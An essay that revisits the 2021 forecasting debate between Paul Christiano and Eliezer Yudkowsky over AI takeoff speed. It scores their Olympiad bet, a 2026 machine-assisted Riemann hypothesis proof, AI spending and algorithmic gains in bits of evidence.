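In September 2021 Christiano offered to bet with Yudkowsky about almost anything, including benchmark scores, wages, robots and the economic value of language models. Yudkowsky had been arguing that reality keeps surprising people who think like Christiano. Christiano replied that people who believed this should be able to name a prediction he would get wrong. They took two months to agree on one question, about a mathematics contest for school pupils.

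### Why was it so hard to find a bet?

In their logged discussion with Cotra, Christiano and Yudkowsky each think the present looks just as one would expect if his own view were right, so each waits for the other to predict something strange. Both also forecast the near future by extending trends and asking what superforecasters think. Yudkowsky offered one prediction, that AI would take less and less time to go from first managing a task to beating the best humans at it. But he feared that somebody would then collect the data and find that the times were already shrinking, and that Christiano would simply predict that the trend would continue.

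Yudkowsky expected surprises but did not know where they would come. He could not have predicted in 2015 that Go programs were about to improve sharply, so he would have had to bet on many trends at once. Cotra suggested doing this with a set of benchmarks. Researchers already knew roughly how scores rose with model size, so the two sides could bet on how many scores would rise faster than those trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky agreed in principle, but nobody set up the bet. He doubted that they could agree on what counted as a break from trend. He also expected benchmark trends to hold, partly because developers try to raise benchmark scores.

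Yudkowsky and Christiano's sharpest disagreements would be settled too late to be useful. Yudkowsky asked for the least impressive thing that could not happen before world output had doubled over a four-year period. Christiano answered that his view strictly ruled out only things that would themselves cause such a doubling. If Yudkowsky is right about what follows, there will be little time to make use of the result.

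They disagreed even about what past results had shown. Christiano first put DeepMind's Go programs about five or six years ahead of schedule. He then recalculated using Elo points, a measure of playing strength. The best version was about 3,200 points above the leading program of 2012, and programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so at that rate DeepMind had made 16 years of progress in five. After allowing for better hardware and for flaws in the ratings, he settled on about ten years ahead, enough for AI Impacts to call the jump substantial. He still thought the jump was weak evidence about a crowded field like AI.

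### What makes a good test?

A good test is an event to which the two sides give very different probabilities in advance. The likelihood ratio is then far from one, and its base-2 logarithm gives the evidence in bits. If one forecaster gives an event an 80 per cent chance and another gives it 20 per cent, there are two bits of evidence for the first forecaster if it happens and two bits for the second if it doesn't. If both give it 90 per cent, the outcome doesn't favour either forecaster, however dramatic the event is.

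For many of the signs that Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed, only one of them or neither gave a probability. Those signs can still be suggestive, but any weight we give them depends partly on a guess about what the missing probabilities would have been.

### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky estimated the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025, under the contest's time limits. Roughly the top twelfth of contestants win gold. Christiano said 8 per cent and Yudkowsky said at least 16 per cent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16. Christiano published the terms of their bet early in 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

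If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08), or one bit. If no AI did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84), or about 0.13 bits. The gains are unequal because both men thought gold unlikely, so its absence would have surprised neither. By his own probabilities, each could expect to gain only about a twentieth of a bit. It was a weak test, and they chose it mainly because they could find nothing better.

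In July 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that he had lost. His forecast was still more accurate than those of the forecasters both men treated as a default. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters put the probability of an AI winning gold by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and AI experts put it at 8.6 per cent.

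Christiano had put 4 per cent on an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years. To prevent arguments, he fixed a rule that the hardest problem would be number 6, unless number 6 was geometry, or number 6 was algebra and number 3 was combinatorics, in which case it would be number 3. The rule mattered in 2024, when two DeepMind programs together solved four problems and finished one point short of gold. They solved number 6, which only five human contestants fully solved. But number 6 was algebra that year and number 3 was combinatorics, so number 3 counted as the hardest, and the programs failed to solve it. They had also taken up to three days over some problems. In 2025 the hardest problem under the rule was number 6, and neither company's model found the right answer.

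So the hardest problem went as Christiano expected. He gets no formal credit for this, because Yudkowsky never gave a probability for it.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals reveal little about how far AI had advanced. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates Olympiad problems from 5 (easiest) to 50 (hardest). The models solved the five problems rated between 5 and 25 but not the one rated 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had as many as five problems rated 25 or below. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 from an American contest that spring. Epoch AI did think the models had become more reliable, since each had only one attempt and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

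Most of Christiano's 8 per cent came from the possibility of an easy year, since he thought that one of the four contests would probably suit machines. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest said that the five easiest problems of 2015 would have suited a specialised program so well that it might have scored 35 points without coming close to solving the sixth.

Christiano had also written beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. The second change requires a likelihood ratio of 2.3, slightly higher than the ratio from the bet itself. But he said he would update less if AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

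It is odd that he promised so much, because he gave good reasons for thinking the bet was barely relevant. He had never worked on theorem proving, and he and Yudkowsky favoured similar methods for it. There was hardly any trend to extrapolate. Few people had worked on the problem, so a sudden success would not contradict his claim that crowded fields progress smoothly. There was also little money in it, so the bet could not test whether heavy investment comes before important AI. A commenter thought that observers should multiply Yudkowsky's credibility by about 1.05 instead of 2, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

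The type of system that won also gives Christiano some support. The winners were language models, descended from the systems he expected to keep improving by familiar means, although in 2022 a specialised theorem prover had looked like the natural candidate.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2021, Yudkowsky raised the example of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. If the conjecture is true, the number of primes below any given size stays as close as possible to its predicted value. Yudkowsky chose this example because a proof would earn almost nothing, and he thought one could easily come before AI had any large effect on the economy. He thought Christiano's account was about products and investment, so a famous proof in an otherwise ordinary economy might not fit it.

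Christiano gave a one-third probability that an automated proof would come before the world economy was growing at a sustained 7 per cent a year. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 90 per cent, which would have made this a strong test. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying he was confident that such growth would not come before the end of the world, but much less confident that the proof would. He put the probability of a proof by then at about 65 per cent if there was a fairly long time left, and 40 per cent if there were only about five years, because people in a hurry might never get round to it.

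These are probabilities of different events. If growth reached 7 per cent, then AI proved the hypothesis, and then the world ended, Yudkowsky's event would have happened and Christiano's would not. If Yudkowsky thought growth would never reach 7 per cent before AI proved the hypothesis, his 40 to 65 per cent applies to Christiano's event too, and the likelihood ratio is between 1.2 and 1.95. If he thought growth would come first in a fifth of the cases where AI finds a proof, the upper figure falls to 1.56.

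On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of an argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, after volunteers had compiled the code, confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and run it through several independent checkers. The world economy was growing at about 3 per cent a year at the time.

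Whether this is an "automated" proof depends on how much a human may contribute. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account at length. He planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me". He credits Claude with the decisive idea of replacing a tool missing from ordinary arithmetic with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge says he has not mastered large parts of the argument. Claude and Alpöge also drafted a version in ordinary prose, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he decided not to publish it.

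Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, objects to the claim that AI did this alone. Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided the work for months, and Marcus doubts that current AI could have managed without him. An earlier failure supports his doubt. Anthropic reported in August that when somebody asked Claude to prove the hypothesis, it failed but found a new partial result. The later success may also owe something to better methods, since Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

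The two men wanted to know whether AI could do mathematics this hard before it transformed the economy, and for that purpose the proof should count. Alpöge chose the direction, but Claude produced most of the argument, which Alpöge can't yet explain from end to end. If "automated" means that no mathematician steered the AI, the event has not happened yet.

The proof still does little to separate the two views, because Christiano had second thoughts almost at once. When the discussion resumed on 24 September 2021, he said that a proof was "not that surprising". He thought formal mathematics was around the middle of the useful things that AI might learn to do, or lower, because it resembles board games. He also thought there was an obvious approach that was working reasonably well. He expected growth of 7 per cent to come fairly late, which left plenty of time for a proof first. If this means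 that he had raised his probability from a third to a half, the likelihood ratio is between 0.8 and 1.3, and the proof provides less than half a bit of evidence for either view.

Yudkowsky's reaction in 2026 was much stronger. He called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI and argued that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can test, including improving AI. He added that nobody could dismiss the result as AI solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it, because people had named this problem in advance. Forecasters had expected the result much later. Mowshowitz notes that the forecasting site Metaculus predicted a date of about 2035 just before the announcement, and one in the 2040s as recently as July.

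Naming a problem in advance deals with the worry about selection, but it doesn't show that the problem requires general AI. Yudkowsky himself warned in 2021 that existing methods might happen to suit the Riemann hypothesis while still being far from general AI. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, accepts that the proof makes short timelines more likely but considers it lucky that AI has become superhuman at research before it can act independently in much of the world. The proof is strong evidence that AI is advancing faster than almost everyone expected, but weak evidence about whether the final advance to general AI will be sudden.

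### Spending and programmers' pay

Yudkowsky was more willing to name signs that would favour Christiano. He said that once spending on a single AI project passed $50 billion, an outside observer should begin to weakly suspect that Christiano was right. He thought spending of $10 trillion might be 20 times as likely under Christiano's view as under his own, which would be 4.3 bits of evidence for Christiano.

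Whether anyone has passed $50 billion depends on what we count, because Yudkowsky referred in one place to money invested in a model and in another to "AGI megaprojects". No known training run has cost $50 billion. But OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025 that they would spend $500 billion on the Stargate data centres over four years, and the four largest technology companies plan to invest a combined total of up to $740 billion in 2026. Christiano had warned that developers would build new models partly out of old ones, which would make the cost of any single model unclear.

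Suppose, for illustration, that the likelihood ratio rises by the same factor with each tenfold increase in spending, from 1 at $50 billion to 20 at $10 trillion. A project that really cost $500 billion would then give a ratio of about 3.7, or 1.9 bits in Christiano's favour. Stargate has not spent that much yet, and its data centres also serve customers, so one bit is a more reasonable figure for now.

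The AI industry's growth also supports Christiano's view. He said in 2021 that if AI stayed small, he would take this as significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because he expected spending to reach absurd levels quite fast. It has since done so, which Yudkowsky's view allowed for but did not require. Christiano also suggested betting on a training run that cost $1 billion, which he thought far more likely than Yudkowsky did. Nobody had taken the bet, but Dario Amodei said in 2024 that developers were already training models at about that price.

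Yudkowsky guessed that another sign of Christiano's world would be ordinary, fairly good programmers earning $20 million a year. The median American software developer earned about $133,000 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so pay would have to rise 150-fold. That gap doesn't count against Christiano, because he replied to a $10 million version of this prediction that he never expected many programmers to earn so much. He also didn't expect anyone to spend $10 trillion on a single model until after people had faced the danger of misaligned AI.

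### Does one clever idea ever beat four times the compute?

The most useful prediction of 2021 may be Christiano's about how AI improves. He said he would be surprised if a clever innovation helped more than quadrupling spending on computing power, and that within a few years he would be very surprised. He defined an innovation as an idea that takes little work to find compared with all the work already done on the problem, and he counted only improvements on tasks that many people were already trying to do better.

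Yudkowsky immediately asked about the transformer. Christiano guessed that it would fall short of the threshold, then looked up the original paper, which reported results on two standard translation tests. Researchers measure such a gain by how much less computing the new method needs to match the old method's score. By Christiano's reading, the transformer needed about a hundredth as much for English to German and a tenth as much for English to French. Both gains were far above fourfold, though the exact figures depend on which older systems are used for comparison, since some combined several separately trained models and so needed more computing.

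Christiano still held to his prediction for the future, because he expected such gains to keep shrinking. He guessed that the largest gain still available in machine translation was already below tenfold, and that for tasks important enough to transform the world it would be below twofold. Ten or twenty people finding a hundredfold gain as transformative AI approached would be very far from what he expected. Yudkowsky expected more gains as large as the transformer's. He added that a new idea might look only slightly better at first and become four or ten times better after a couple of years of work, which makes the size of a gain harder to judge.

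Later research gives each view some support. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023. They reported that the innovations they tested in small models accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and that adding others from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Most of the gain they could explain came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer, whose advantage grows as models get larger.

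Most innovations were small, as Christiano thought, but one was enormous and its full value appeared only at scale, as Yudkowsky thought. In 2021 Christiano had cited a comparison that put well-tuned LSTMs only about three times behind transformers, while Yudkowsky had suspected that the older methods would stop working altogether if scaled up far enough. The new results are closer to Yudkowsky's view on this point, although they mostly cover years before the prediction.

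The same figures bear on another of Christiano's predictions, that the computing power needed for a given task would usually fall by less than half each year. A 22,000-fold gain over 11 years is about 2.5-fold a year, which is faster than he expected. A 100-fold gain, the upper limit for small models, is only about 1.5-fold a year, which fits his prediction.

Since 2021, the best candidate for another big innovation is the reasoning model. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, a 2025 analysis from Epoch AI, estimates that on some benchmarks the improvement was as large as the one from the transformer. Taken at face value, this breaks Christiano's fourfold limit, but it doesn't clearly meet his conditions. Reasoning models also use much more computing power to answer each question, so part of the gain comes from the extra computing power. OpenAI was one of the largest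 laboratories in the field, not a small team working on a neglected problem. And the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model about four months after OpenAI's first, as one would expect in a crowded field.

Reasoning models also fit both of another pair of predictions from 2021, so they don't help decide between the two views. GPT-3 often seemed not to grasp what was going on. Yudkowsky expected this weakness to disappear only after a big change in design, while Christiano thought that larger networks would be enough, perhaps with a different training objective. Christiano listed some possible changes to find out what Yudkowsky meant by big. One was to let the network take random internal actions and train it on the results by reinforcement learning, which Yudkowsky said sounded large. Reasoning models do something similar when they write out varied chains of thought and learn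 from the ones that succeed. This could count as either the big change Yudkowsky predicted or the new training objective Christiano allowed for.

If "very surprising" means a 15 per cent chance, and Yudkowsky would have given 60 per cent to another gain above fourfold, a clear case of such a gain would be two bits of evidence for his view. Reasoning models are not a clear case, so they provide perhaps half a bit. There may be a better case inside OpenAI, where pretraining loss began to fall much faster in 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether one idea or many caused that.

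### How did other forecasters do?

Todd has produced the closest thing to the basket of trends that Yudkowsky wanted to bet on. In October 2026 he scored forecasts covering the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

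Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters did, but he still badly underestimated it. He expected AI to score 32 per cent on the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030, but it reached 94 per cent by September 2026. He expected 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but AI scored 53 per cent a year before then. Most forecasters thought AI would complete three-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026, and it could do so in April. Todd had given AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027.

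He attributes his errors partly to how quickly low scores can become high ones. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 per cent on a test takes as long as going from 10 to 20. He also didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he assumed a rate between that and the earlier, slower one.

Yudkowsky said in 2021 that collections of trends would sometimes break upward, and that benchmarks would show this better than any single prediction. Todd's results fit that. But Todd compared AI with what people expected by a certain date, whereas Cotra's proposed bet was about how much performance would improve with each increase in model size. Faster spending or research feedback can make AI beat the forecasters' dates without any new idea that breaks the relationship between size and performance. One of the most accurate forecasts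 on Todd's list came from *AI 2027*, which is built around research feedback. Todd says progress has been 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it describes.

Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would take less and less time to go from competent to superhuman has also held up well. In chess, computers took decades to go from strong amateur play to beating the world champion. In mathematics, AI went from a gold medal in a school contest to the Riemann hypothesis in 16 months. However, Christiano had agreed that such progress would take years instead of decades, so the speed is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

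### The results so far

| Prediction | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8% | 16% | Yes | 1 bit for Yudkowsky |
| AI solves the hardest Olympiad problem by 2025 | 4% | No figure | No | None |
| Automated proof of the Riemann hypothesis before 7% growth | 33%, then "not that surprising" | 40–65% for a proof before the end of the world | Yes, if human guidance is allowed | At most 1 bit for Yudkowsky, probably under half |
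| More than $50 billion spent on one AI project | Expected far more | Allowed, not expected | Yes for data centres, no known training run | About 1 bit for Christiano |
| $10 trillion spent on one model | Not before AI is already dangerous | Up to 20 times likelier if Christiano is right | No | None yet |
| Ordinary programmers earn $10–20 million a year | Not expected | Thought Christiano expected it | No | None |
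| A cheap innovation beats four times the compute | Very surprising | Expected | Arguable | Perhaps half a bit for Yudkowsky |
| Compute needed for a task falls by less than half a year | Expected | No figure | No for large models, yes for small ones | Slightly against Christiano |

Adding up the last column would be a mistake because some of the tests overlap. The Olympiad and the Riemann hypothesis both tested whether mathematics is easier for AI than people thought, so anyone who learned in 2025 that it is should have been less surprised in 2026. The revenue test, which adds one or two bits for gradualism, overlaps with the growth in spending in the same way. The weights for spending and innovation also rest on probabilities that nobody wrote down at the time.

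### Tests still running

Some of the signs that would worry Christiano are becoming easier to check, such as a giant project in which Google automates its own work with little effect on the wider economy. Anthropic now looks a little like this, since AI has probably helped double its rate of progress while national productivity figures have hardly moved. But Anthropic also sells tens of billions of dollars' worth of AI a year, which is a substantial effect on the wider economy. The sign would become clear if AI companies' progress kept accelerating while their sales levelled off.

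Another of Christiano's signs was AI that could fully replace programmers while investment in improving it stayed small. Investment is already too large for this to happen. He also named AI that could run an automated factory for building more factories but went unused or had little economic effect. But Yudkowsky agreed that if Tesla were preparing a factory able to copy itself, including its chips, solar panels and mined materials, the world would clearly be the one Christiano describes. No company is close to this. Christiano expects a factory that can fully copy itself only once economic output is already doubling in four years, though he expects robots to do much more factory work before then.

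He proposed the most direct test in a comment under the Olympiad post. He saw more than a 25 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 10 per cent a year for four consecutive years before 2045, clearly because of automation. Yudkowsky would win if the end seemed too close for four such years to happen first, for instance if output grew by 50 per cent in one year after growing by less than 10 per cent the year before.

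This bet is easier for Christiano to win than the four-year test. Four years of 10 per cent growth raise output by only 46 per cent. In the earlier example, where AI's output quadruples every year, Christiano loses the four-year test, but growth runs at 19, 58, 142 and 233 per cent in successive years, so he would win the bet. The bet therefore tests whether there will be a few years of visible, AI-driven growth before the end, which is closer to what the two men disagree about.

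Yudkowsky gave no probability in reply. If his probability was 5 per cent, four such years would provide 2.3 bits of evidence for Christiano's view, and their absence would provide about a third of a bit for Yudkowsky's. The four years would have to start by 2041. Christiano admitted that the terms were unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.
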